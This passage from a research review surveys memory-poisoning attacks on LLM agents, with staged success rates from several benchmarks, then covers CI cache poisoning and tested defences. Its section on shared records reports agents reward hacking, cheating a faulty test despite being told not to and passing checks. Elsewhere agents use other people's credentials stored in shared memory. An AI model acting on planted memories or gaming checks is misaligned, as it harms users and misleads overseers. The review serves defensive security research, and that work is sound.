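Each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker gets 100 hostile documents in front of an assistant. The assistant stores something from 80 of them, later runs retrieve 40 of those entries, and the runs act on 12. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. Reporting the 80% write rate as the attack's success rate would overstate the harm almost sevenfold.

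The formula describes a single later run, but a stored entry can usually affect more than one. Suppose ten runs follow, each with a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, and the overall chance of harm would rise from 0.12 to 0.64. Real runs aren't independent, because similar requests tend to retrieve the same entries. Even so, one experiment can affect a small share of tasks but a large share of users.

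For a poisoned cache, the last factor is close to 1, because a job executes whatever it restores. Poisoned memory takes effect only if a model follows the entry's instructions or treats its claims as true, and the experiments differ most on this factor.

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean how often hostile content reaches memory, while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, use it to mean how often the final answer follows the attacker's wishes.

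### Two early attacks and the access they assumed

AgentPoison (2024) targeted agents that look up stored examples before they act. As Wang and colleagues point out, it assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. This sets P(write) to 1, so the results cover only the stages after the write.

MINJA (2025), short for memory injection attack, required much less of the attacker, who was an ordinary user able only to send queries. The agent itself turned those queries into memories that other users' sessions later read. According to Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, MINJA's creators reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that the attack achieved its goal over 70% of the time on most datasets. The attack depended on a memory shared between users, and the attacker had to prepare separate text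 for each question they targeted.

Many newer memory systems extract what seems important from incoming text and rewrite it, which can discard or break up a hostile entry. Wang and colleagues tested the two older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, on three kinds of agent. With a plain document store, AgentPoison corrupted 43–72% of the targeted answers and MINJA 6–45%. With Mem0, which extracts and rewrites text, AgentPoison's rate fell to 2% or less and MINJA's to 3–14%. These figures may somewhat understate how well the older attacks work, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation and used both attacks as baselines for their own.

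### MPBench: the same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering tasks such as email, web browsing and running code. In each case, the agent processes a document or tool result that contains hostile content. The researchers then check the agent's memory, start a new session with a related request and look for the attacker's influence.

The paper tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Stored content influenced the next session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. These second rates combine retrieval and action, the last two factors of the formula, because the benchmark doesn't separate them. Multiplying the storage and influence rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 6% for OpenClaw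 and 43% for Hermes. The paper's headline attack success rate of about 50% is an average across the two agents and counts only whether the content was stored.

Because both agents used the same model, the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes has looser rules about what to save to memory. It also puts its memory in the system instructions at the start of every session, so stored entries are always in the model's context. OpenClaw's memory is read only when the agent decides to search it.

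The four ways of writing a memory gave very different results:

- **Direct requests to remember something.** On OpenClaw, the plainest of these reached memory in only 18% of cases, but 44% of those that did influenced the next session. That was the highest rate of influence for any attack on OpenClaw.
- **Standing instructions to save anything relevant.** False facts that fitted such instructions reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes.
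- **Summaries of long conversations.** Hostile content survived into the summary in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes, which starts summarising after only 2,200 characters.
- **Procedures learned from finished tasks.** Only Hermes creates these. It stored a hostile step in 58% of cases and followed it later in 62% of those.

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that another model might behave differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, they gave the agent the hostile content in a block labelled as external data instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. An agent in normal use would not always get such a clear label.

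### Sleeper memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three stages separately. They tested six models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and where they could, they copied how each product presents documents and memories. They used an automated search to produce a reusable attack text, then inserted it into news articles, legal filings, code and other realistic documents. They designed 500 of their 700 test cases to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user, and the other 200 to change how it used its tools.

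Most models had high write rates when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of conversational cases and 91.5% of tool cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89% and 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of the conversational memories but only 6.5% of those meant to change its actions.

These rates depend on the attack and the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. As a baseline, Pulipaka and colleagues tried a cruder text disguised as a user review, and GPT-5.5 stored it in about 4% of the conversational cases. GPT-5.5 was also much less likely to store the false memory when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

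For the later stages, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones themselves and started a new session. They didn't wait for each model to store the false memory, which would have left only 15 tool cases for Claude. Half of the new requests were on the same subject as the false memory, and half were unrelated.

In the tool cases, a separate model that selects memories retrieved the false one for 94–98% of related requests. Once the false memory was in their context, the agents acted on it in 60–89% of cases. For unrelated requests, the retrieval rate fell to 13–18% and the action rate to 6–17%.

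The 60–89% range also appears in the abstract of *Hidden in Memory*, where it is easy to misread because it excludes every case in which the model never stored the memory. The conference listing obscures this by describing the range as a share of successful injections, whereas the results table gives it as a share of successful retrievals. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated rates for the whole chain, which were 3–66% for tool actions on related requests and 0–5% on unrelated ones. For conversational behaviour, the rates were 41–74% on related requests and 0–1% on unrelated ones.

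Claude had the lowest rate for tool actions, almost entirely because it rarely stored the false memory. When the memory was already in its context, Claude acted on it in 60% of related cases. With shared state, the run that writes an entry may use a different model from the run that reads it. A resistant model would lose most of its advantage if it read a store that a more easily fooled model had filled.

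Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi, a Chinese assistant, did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that the laboratory findings carry over to real products but are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed. The tests covered only the stage where the assistant writes to memory.

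Newer models aren't reliably safer. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, without any defence, on 1,227 cases in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that happens to share its name with Wang and colleagues' attack. Poisoned memory produced the attacker's answer in 55% of cases on GPT-4o and 67% on the newer GPT-5, the highest rate of the ten. Some cases used several entries that were harmless separately but misleading together, so an investigator who examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

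### MemoryDojo: what happens over many sessions

After an assistant in daily use reads a hostile document, it does many other tasks, most of them unrelated to that document. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 155 sequences of sessions built from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. A hostile passage appears once, in a tool result, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks while its memory keeps updating.

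They compared five memory systems, mainly using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. In sequences limited to one kind of work, four of the systems stored some form of the passage in at least 98% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The systems differed much more in the later stages. A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, retrieved hostile content in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which stores relationships between facts, did so in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the passage word for word, but its search returned only facts that didn't include it.

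When agents retrieved hostile content, they acted on it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0. Overall, the attacker's goal appeared in 8–21% of later tasks. Yang and colleagues then used another model to improve the attack text for each memory system, which raised the range to 9–46%. For Letta, which always keeps some memories in the agent's context, the improved text had little effect on retrieval but raised the rate at which agents acted on retrieved hostile content from 24% to 64%.

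| Experiment | Written | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | Not separated | 17% of stored entries | About 6% |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | Not separated | 65% of stored entries | About 43% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, tool actions, related requests | 6.5–97% | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, tool actions, unrelated requests | 6.5–97% | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |
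| Yang and colleagues, original attack text | 61–99% | 33–90% of later tasks | 14–24% | 8–21% of later tasks |

The ranges run across models or memory systems, so multiplying the highest figures in a row doesn't give the highest overall rate.

MemoryDojo also shows hostile content spreading within a memory. An agent that acts on a planted entry may record what it did, creating a second entry with the same instruction. This happened in all five systems, and the improved attack texts made it more common. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place, so an investigator would have to search everything the agent had written since.

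### When memory already holds the right information

Many experiments start with an empty memory, where a planted entry has no legitimate entries to compete with. Sunil and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a version of MINJA on an agent that answers questions about patients' records. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asked about another. With an empty memory, it worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

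The agent was protected partly because it retrieved few entries. When it retrieved ten instead of three, the rates rose again to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. They may be right, but they tested only one pair of patients on two small, already old models. A large store also helps only if it contains correct entries that match the question.

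Yang and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. They loaded each memory system with around 50 harmless sessions, then ran sequences that mixed all four kinds of work.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Memora | 5.3% | 45% |
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% |

The rates per task are low, and every system did better than it had without the earlier sessions. Letta was among the worst systems with an empty memory but the best here, so a test on an empty memory can rank products in the wrong order. With Memora, however, the agent did what the attacker wanted on at least one task in almost half of the sequences. That figure would matter more than the rate per task to an attacker who needs only one misdirected payment.

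Two other experiments found high success rates in memories that were already in use. Wang and colleagues loaded three memory systems with 2,000 legitimate entries and added a single poisoned one. Their attack corrupted 77–95% of the targeted answers, and retrieval hardly declined when they increased the store to 7,000 entries. But the attack works only when a later request contains a phrase the attacker chose, and Wang and colleagues put that phrase in every request they counted. In practice, the attacker would have to get the phrase in front of the agent a second time or guess what the user would type, so the formula needs a fourth factor for the chance of this.

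Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks that didn't need a special phrase. They gave office assistants five days of ordinary emails, meetings and calendar events to remember, then sent each one a hostile email or calendar invitation, such as a false notice that a colleague's email address had changed. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the hostile messages. The average activation rate, measured after retrieval, was about 60%. Again, the later task matched the attack, such as emailing that same colleague.

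The results conflict less than they first appear to. Legitimate memories protect an agent when they match the later request better than the planted entry does, but they help much less when the planted entry is the closest match, such as when only the attacker has written about a change of address.

### Agents that can check the facts

An agent might also resist a false memory by looking up the truth. A Stanford student project tested this with a finance assistant that could see some of the user's transactions. The students trained a small model to write false memories about things like the user's rent. The assistant retrieved them in 96.5% of 600 trials but gave the false figure in only 53, or about 9%.

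The transaction records explain only part of the assistant's resistance to the false memory. It used the false memory in 6.8% of trials when it could see some transactions and in 10.7% when it could see none. Even without the records, it had the user's profile and the correct memory, which probably explain most of its resistance. In a separate test with just 18 questions in each condition, requiring the assistant to use its tools cut the number of answers that used false memories from five to one. The project used small models and invented finances, so it is better evidence that getting a false memory retrieved and getting the assistant to act on it are separate obstacles than of how well a commercial assistant would resist.

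Checking also requires an independent record, which exists for someone's rent but often not for their preferences.

### Memory shared between users

Most of these attacks stayed within one user's memory, and Dash and colleagues explicitly excluded stores that several people share. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a shared store with no attacker. The agent served 99 simulated users of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and kept 763 logins in a common memory. When working for one person, it could come across another person's password and use it. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it holds authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another.

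So and colleagues divided the chain slightly differently, asking whether another user's credential reached the model, whether the model used it and whether the other person's account changed. In their main configuration, the agent's memory search returned someone else's credential for 84.7% of the apps a task required. But with ordinary notes, an agent running on a DeepSeek model used another person's credential in none of 60 runs. When the notes presented the credentials as facts about the current user, the DeepSeek agent used one in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

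In a deliberately harsh follow-up test, the researchers replaced the user's credential for one app in memory with another person's, worded as the user's own record. All seven models they tested used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. As in the patient experiment, the correct information protected the agent when it was available. When the researchers restored the user's own credential beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one on the DeepSeek model and to none on Claude. Stating each credential's owner in the memory also prevented most of the misuse.

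In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's login, so a test that looked only at task completion would have missed these cases. In one of them, the agent used a stranger's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for.

Agents can also pass content to one another without human involvement. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system instructions. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the dedicated memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Blocking one kind of shared state is therefore not enough if agents can still use another. In these experiments, though, the harmful goals came from the system's operator,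 not an outsider.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In November 2026, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, the largest set of experiments on a record that several agents share. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by cheating. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Nobody attacked the agents, and they all had the same tools and permissions.

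Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to cheat and to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. Agents on a team could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted it.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a team, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though the size of the effect varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

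The label itself affected whether agents copied the cheat. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In information-flow terms, the automated check had endorsed the cheat, but the endorsement was unsound because the cheat was code written to pass that check. An AI reviewer did better, rejecting all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. They may have ignored the verdict and learned a method that worked.

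The influence weakened from one run to the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which each could see its neighbours' code. When nobody posted warnings, a single planted cheater led 30% of the other agents to cheat within a few rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The shared record spread a usable trick for the current problem, but there is little sign that it made agents keep cheating later.

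Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. In one experiment, though, a third of the agents on teams cheated without a planted example in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

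### Few experiments involve a difference in privilege

In the attacks that Dash, Pulipaka, Yang, Torres and their colleagues tested, the same agent usually wrote the memory and later read it for the same user. The stranger who wrote the hostile document is less trusted than an assistant that can send a user's email, but there is little or no difference in trust between the session that wrote the memory and the one that read it. In many cases, the stranger could have attempted the same harm immediately with an ordinary prompt injection.

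Yang and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded both in the session that contained the hostile passage and in later tasks, which helps show what memory adds. With the original attack text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 21–25% of first sessions, a higher rate than the average for later tasks in all five memory systems. With the improved text, attacks on every system succeeded more often in later tasks than in the first session. With A-MEM, for example, the rate was 19% in the first session and 44% in later tasks. A delayed attack can therefore be more effective than an immediate one, even when it gains no new permissions.

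Their mixed sequences come closest to testing whether compromise can spread from one area of authority to another, because banking, travel, Slack and office tasks shared a single memory. In four of the five systems, the attacker's goal also appeared during tasks outside the area it was written for, though less often than inside it. The experiments on shared patient records involve a different user's session, but the attacker and the victim have the same rank. The study by So and colleagues included a real difference in authority, since each login gave access to one person's account, but nobody was trying to exploit it.

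None of these experiments reproduces Cline's separate triage and release runs, and it's hard to guess whether the rates would be higher or lower with that setup. A release run does much the same job every night, so an attacker could word an entry to match it, and retrieval might be as reliable as it was for Pulipaka and colleagues' related requests. But a release run often follows fixed steps and has few tools, which gives a model fewer ways to act on a false memory. Researchers could test this by giving the two runs different permissions and counting only the harmful actions that the first run could not have taken itself.

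## Separating caches and artifacts by trust level in build pipelines

Build pipelines already give different jobs different permissions, unlike most of the memory experiments. But for years GitHub had no separate permission for the cache, so a job that couldn't change a project's code could still save files that the next release would run. Under Biba's rules, blocking either the low-trust write or the high-trust read prevents this. GitHub began offering controls for both in 2026. Projects can also limit the damage an attacker can do if both the write and the read succeed.

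### Read-only tokens for jobs that outsiders can start

GitHub gives every job a token, a short-lived pass that the cache service checks before it saves or returns files. Until 26 June 2026, every token allowed both. GitHub now issues a token that can only restore files when two conditions are both true:

- Someone who isn't a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event that started the job.
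- The job runs in the context of the default branch and uses that branch's shared cache.

Cline's triage job met both conditions, because anyone could open an issue and the job ran on the default branch. TanStack's size-measuring job also met them. Both jobs would now get a read-only token.

The ordinary test of an outsider's proposed change meets only the first condition. It saves its files to a cache that only later runs of the same proposal can restore, so GitHub lets it keep write access. In Biba's terms, GitHub has raised the default branch's cache to a high integrity level and given each proposal its own low-integrity cache.

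Seven kinds of event, including code pushes, schedules and manual starts, can still start a job that writes to the default branch's cache. Jobs that use another cache scope, as release jobs often do, also keep full access.

GitHub classifies a job by the event that started it, so maintainers remain responsible for the jobs that can still write to the cache. GitHub's *cache action usage* advises them to give write access only to jobs they have hardened against known workflow flaws. It also warns that GitHub does not sign or verify cache contents.

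The change has little effect on most projects. Low-trust jobs can still restore files from the cache. If one tries to save files, the save fails with a warning in the log, and the job continues. A project that relied on low-trust jobs to fill its cache loses the time savings until it adds a job with a trusted trigger to fill it. GitHub describes the affected jobs as a small set but doesn't give a number.

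The new rule applies to github.com and to GitHub with Data Residency, a hosted version that keeps customers' data in a particular region. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's announcement doesn't mention Enterprise Server, which organisations run themselves.

Depot, which runs its own cache service for GitHub jobs, had a wider version of the same problem. Any repository in an organisation could read entries that another had saved, so a public repository could share a cache with a private one. Depot announced in *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) that only the repository that saved an entry could now read it. This change separates repositories, but not jobs within the same repository.

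### The cache-mode setting

The June rule applies automatically, but it doesn't stop a release job from reading the cache. Developers can block those reads with cache-mode, a setting GitHub introduced in September 2026. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) links the setting to the technique behind recent compromises.

GitHub had set out the design in its community discussion 194493, where it asked developers for comments before settling the details. The setting has three levels:

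- **Write** lets a job restore and save cache entries.
- **Read** lets it restore entries but not save them.
- **None** gives it no access to the cache.

A developer can set one level for a whole workflow (a file defining one or more jobs) and a different level for a single job within it. The cache service enforces the level by checking the job's token, and GitHub says no script or component inside the job can bypass this. This matters because a low-trust job may already be running an attacker's code, which could switch off any restriction the job itself enforced.

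GitHub's proposal made the cache-mode setting opt-in. The default was "write", to keep existing pipelines working, so a project did not benefit until someone edited its configuration. In its September notice, GitHub likewise describes cache-mode as something developers can now use. In the first phase, administrators also could not set a stricter default for a whole organisation. GitHub said it was considering such a policy, perhaps with a list of the repositories or workflows allowed to write to the cache.

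One of GitHub's examples sets cache-mode to "none" for an AI agent that already runs inside GitHub's isolated system for agents, as an extra layer of defence.

One commenter objected to another example, which shows a release job with "write" access, because such a job could restore files that a nightly build had saved. The commenter wanted GitHub to advise against caching in jobs that publish packages, and npm's software to warn developers when they publish from a job that has restored a cache. Another developer had already stopped using caches because the time saved wasn't worth the risk. The discussion drew only twelve top-level comments, so it is weak evidence of what developers in general think. But the objection to the release example is sound, and Cline's nightly release job also restored a cache.

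### Where five project-level controls act

Maintainers can also change the design of their own pipelines. The table shows which step each control blocks and how it would probably have affected the two attacks. The last two columns are inferences from the published accounts, not test results.

| Control | What it blocks | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache in release jobs | High-trust read | Would have closed the suspected route | Would have closed the route |
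| Separate publishing identities | Some of the damage after both steps | Would have limited a stolen nightly token to preview versions | No help, because the attacker reached the production release job |
| Fresh machine for every job | Low-trust writes to the machine itself | No help against a shared cache | No help against a shared cache |
| Triage agent without command or write tools | Low-trust write | Would have stopped an issue title from leading Claude to run code | Not relevant, because no agent took part |
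| Verification before use | High-trust read of files that fail the check | Could have rejected altered libraries | Could have rejected altered libraries |

### Release jobs that restore no cache

If a release job restores nothing from a shared cache, it doesn't matter who could write to that cache. Downloading libraries from the registry instead takes longer, but most projects publish far less often than they run tests, so the extra minutes add up slowly. A large program with nightly releases loses more time.

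In December 2024, attackers got their code running in the build of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and poisoned its cache. According to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner followed. The project's own release job produced the first two using files from that cache. The attackers published the other two with a still-active token for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. A release job without a cache would have kept the miner out of the first two releases, but it can't stop someone who already has a working token.

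This control is also easy to check, because an auditor or a program only has to see whether the publishing job uses the cache, not work out who can write to it. Zizmor, a program that looks for security mistakes in pipeline configurations, tests for cache poisoning. OpenRewrite's *Find cache poisoning vulnerabilities* describes a similar test, based on zizmor's, that flags caches in jobs that publish software. Setting cache-mode to "none" makes checking even simpler, because the developer doesn't have to find every component that might restore a cache.

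Turning off the cache takes less work than securing it, but rebuilding everything is impractical for some projects. In the documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, GitHub recommends that these projects check restored files before use, clear caches regularly and give cache entries short-lived names that belong to one workflow. It also recommends signing the cache and verifying the signature before using the files.

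### Separate identities for nightly and production releases

Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions as a separate package under a separate publisher. An attacker could still poison the cache and take over the nightly job that reads it, but would reach only the people who had chosen to install nightly versions.

npm has since introduced another way to limit what a stolen credential can do. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token, available since 18 September, that lets an automated job submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. npm rejects any attempt to publish directly with the token.

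If Cline's surviving token had been of this kind, whoever held it in February could have submitted the unauthorised version but could not have released it alone. TanStack used short-lived identities instead of tokens like Cline's, so changing token permissions would not have affected the May attack. TanStack complained that nobody reviews individual releases before npm accepts them. Requiring a maintainer's approval is one way to add that review, though its value depends on how closely the maintainer looks at the package.

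GitHub states two limits of stage-only tokens. The holder can still deprecate versions and move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default, so projects should guard these tokens as carefully as any other token with write access. They are also optional, so existing tokens that can publish directly still work. npm aims to remove direct publishing in January 2027 for tokens that skip two-factor authentication, which would force projects still publishing that way to change.

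### A fresh machine for every job

If a pipeline destroys each machine when its job ends, nothing the job left on disk or in memory can reach the next job. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends this for projects that run jobs on their own machines. It also advises against keeping sensitive data on those machines, because anyone who can start a job can access them.

Running each job on a fresh machine blocks low-trust writes to the workspace but not to the cache, because a cache exists to carry files from one machine to the next. A project that always uses fresh machines can therefore still restore poisoned files. The control matters most for projects like Astar and PyTorch, which Khan and Stawinski found were reusing their own machines.

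### Agents that can't run commands or write

Replacing a triage agent with a plain call to a language model, as OpenAI did in its Codex repository, prevents the low-trust write because the model can't run code or save a file, even if the text it reads fools it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in pipelines, became generally available in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), it gives the agent read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own limited permissions make any changes. GitHub recommends using it instead of connecting an agent directly to an event such as a new comment.

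InfoQ adds that these protections don't cover custom jobs or any write permissions that developers grant the agent directly. Using the product therefore doesn't guarantee the separation, and someone still has to check the project's configuration. The agent's output also still flows to the job that makes the change. That output may contain a bad request, and narrow permissions only limit what the job can do with it.

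### Checking an artifact before using it

A release job usually needs its artifacts, so the main way to protect it when it reads them is to verify them first. Verification is a form of endorsement, so it is only as trustworthy as the source of the value the artifacts are checked against.

A job can check an artifact's source and contents, which would have protected Rust and RSSHub. It can also compare the artifact's fingerprint with a trusted record or verify a signature from the job that made it. Signatures can separate trust levels only if low-trust jobs can't access the signing key.

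A signature identifies who signed a file, but the signer may have built it from bad material. Y-Security's cheat sheet notes that malicious content often gets into artifacts through shared caches. The release job would then receive a poisoned artifact that came from the correct job and had a genuine signature.

### What SLSA requires of a build service

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software from tampering between its source code and its users. It has three build levels. At level 1, each package comes with provenance describing how the producer built it. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and prevents a project's own build steps from accessing the signing keys.

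SLSA's isolation rules cover several of the routes already described. Concurrent builds must not be able to influence each other. A build must not be able to leave anything behind that affects the environment of a later one, which rules out reusing machines without wiping them. A build must also be unable to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. SLSA's test for this last rule is that a build's output must be identical with or without the cache.

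Poisoned caches fail that test by definition, so GitHub's cache permissions before June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the rule. The commenter who objected to GitHub's release example also said that avoiding caches in publishing jobs would encourage "true SLSA L3 compliance".

But these rules apply to the build service, and SLSA doesn't require the service to stop a project from choosing a risky build. A maintainer can use a service that meets level 3 and still run strangers' code in a job with too much access.

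### Why valid provenance didn't protect TanStack's users

According to trackr.live, the 84 malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance. The provenance accurately linked the packages to TanStack's repository and release job, because the attacker's code had published them from inside that job, without a forged signature or stolen signing key.

Provenance is evidence of which process built a package, but it can be genuine even if someone tampered with an input to that process. SLSA's provenance format can list what a build used, but even level 3 requires only a best effort to make the list complete. A package can therefore have valid provenance that doesn't mention a cache the build used. Khan showed this with a toy program in 2024.

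The unauthorised Cline release in February lacked the usual provenance because somebody had published it from outside the pipeline with a stolen token. Software that required provenance would have rejected that release but accepted TanStack's package in May, which had it.

In GitHub's discussion, one developer suggested recording in the provenance whether a build had read from a cache. Cautious users could then refuse packages whose builds had used cached files, though the record wouldn't show whether those files were safe.

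### Measurements of adoption, mistakes and cost

The evidence for these designs is mainly reasoning and service providers' documentation. The reasoning is strong for the simplest controls. If no low-trust job can write to a cache, or no release job reads it, files can't pass from one to the other through that cache. Neither GitHub's announcement of the June change nor its cache documentation reports testing how many vulnerable projects the change protected.

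Researchers at the security company Kaspersky used a new feature of one of its products to review pipelines in the most popular GitHub repositories, and found eight with critical misconfigurations that could lead to a supply-chain compromise (Davison, 2026, *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues*). This confirms that well-known projects still make serious errors, but it doesn't show how many projects share a cache between trust levels, because the most popular repositories aren't typical and a critical misconfiguration need not involve a cache.

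Adoption probably depends most on which controls are on by default. Houwing describes how slowly GitHub's earlier improvements reached existing projects. In February 2023, GitHub made the standard job token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories. Older ones had to opt in, as existing organisations still do for many of the protections added over the past year. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) concludes that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use these tools.

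Maintainers have to adopt cache-mode and stage-only tokens themselves, but other recent changes took effect without any action from them. InfoQ (2026) found that many of the changes GitHub made between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. The June cache rule is one example. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes another, in which GitHub's standard component for copying code onto a machine no longer fetches outsiders' code by default in jobs with the triggers that attackers most often exploit. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that from 2 November GitHub also restricted by default the kind of trigger that TanStack's size-measuring job used. These last two changes act before any cache write, by making it harder for outsiders' code to run in a privileged context.

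GitHub's engineers don't expect any one of these measures to be enough. Attacks combine several weaknesses, so Ose and Steindler describe choosing the changes that break the most damaging links.

Keeping separate caches costs little money. GitHub gives each repository 10 gigabytes free, and a project that fully used a 50-gigabyte limit would pay $2.80 a month. The larger drawbacks are slower builds and the time maintainers spend reorganising jobs, for which GitHub publishes no comparable figures.

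Measuring attacks on caches is difficult too. Trackr.live found that GitHub's audit log had no record of the write that poisoned TanStack's cache. Since June, a refused save has left a warning in the job's own log, but a harmless job that tries to save its files leaves the same warning, so a maintainer can't tell how many attacks the rule has stopped by counting warnings.

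## Tested defences for agent memory and shared workspaces

Unlike a release job, which can rebuild its libraries instead of using a cache, an assistant needs memory to be useful. Defences for memory therefore have to stop the few harmful entries and let the rest through. They can intervene before the agent stores an entry, while it is stored, when a later run reads it, or when that run tries to act on it.

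### Detectors that look for hostile text

Developers can screen incoming text with a detector built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors on hostile and harmless inputs from MPBench. PromptArmor, which prompts a large language model to look for injections, caught 68% of the hostile inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. PIGuard caught 38% with almost no false alarms. DataFilter caught 23% and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 48%, but PromptArmor's fell to 62%.

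PromptArmor's detection rate depended heavily on how an attack was worded. It caught 84% of attacks that contained an explicit sign of manipulation, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on a GPT model, it caught 85% of their hostile messages phrased as orders and 6% of the politely worded ones. DataFilter caught none of either kind. A detector has little to recognise in a false notice that a colleague has changed address, because the same sentence would be harmless if it were true.

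### Telling the model what not to store

Another approach is to instruct the assistant not to form memories from outside content. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a plain instruction did little for GPT-5.5, which still stored 95% of the false conversational memories. That rate fell to 1% after they improved the instruction with GEPA, an automated optimiser.

They then adapted the attack by repeating their search for an effective attack text with access to the defended prompt. Against the optimised instruction, the rate rose from 1% to 15% on GPT-5.5, from 6% to 65% on Kimi, and from 0.4% to between 22% and 25% on DeepSeek (the paper gives two figures). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false memories under either attack.

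Combining the plain instruction with marking outside text as untrusted worked better on some models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi stored about 3% or less even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek stored 56%. A developer who changes an assistant's model would have to retest these instructions.

With the plain and optimised instructions, all the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. This is a narrow test of usefulness because it doesn't cover a user who shares a project plan and expects the assistant to remember its deadline.

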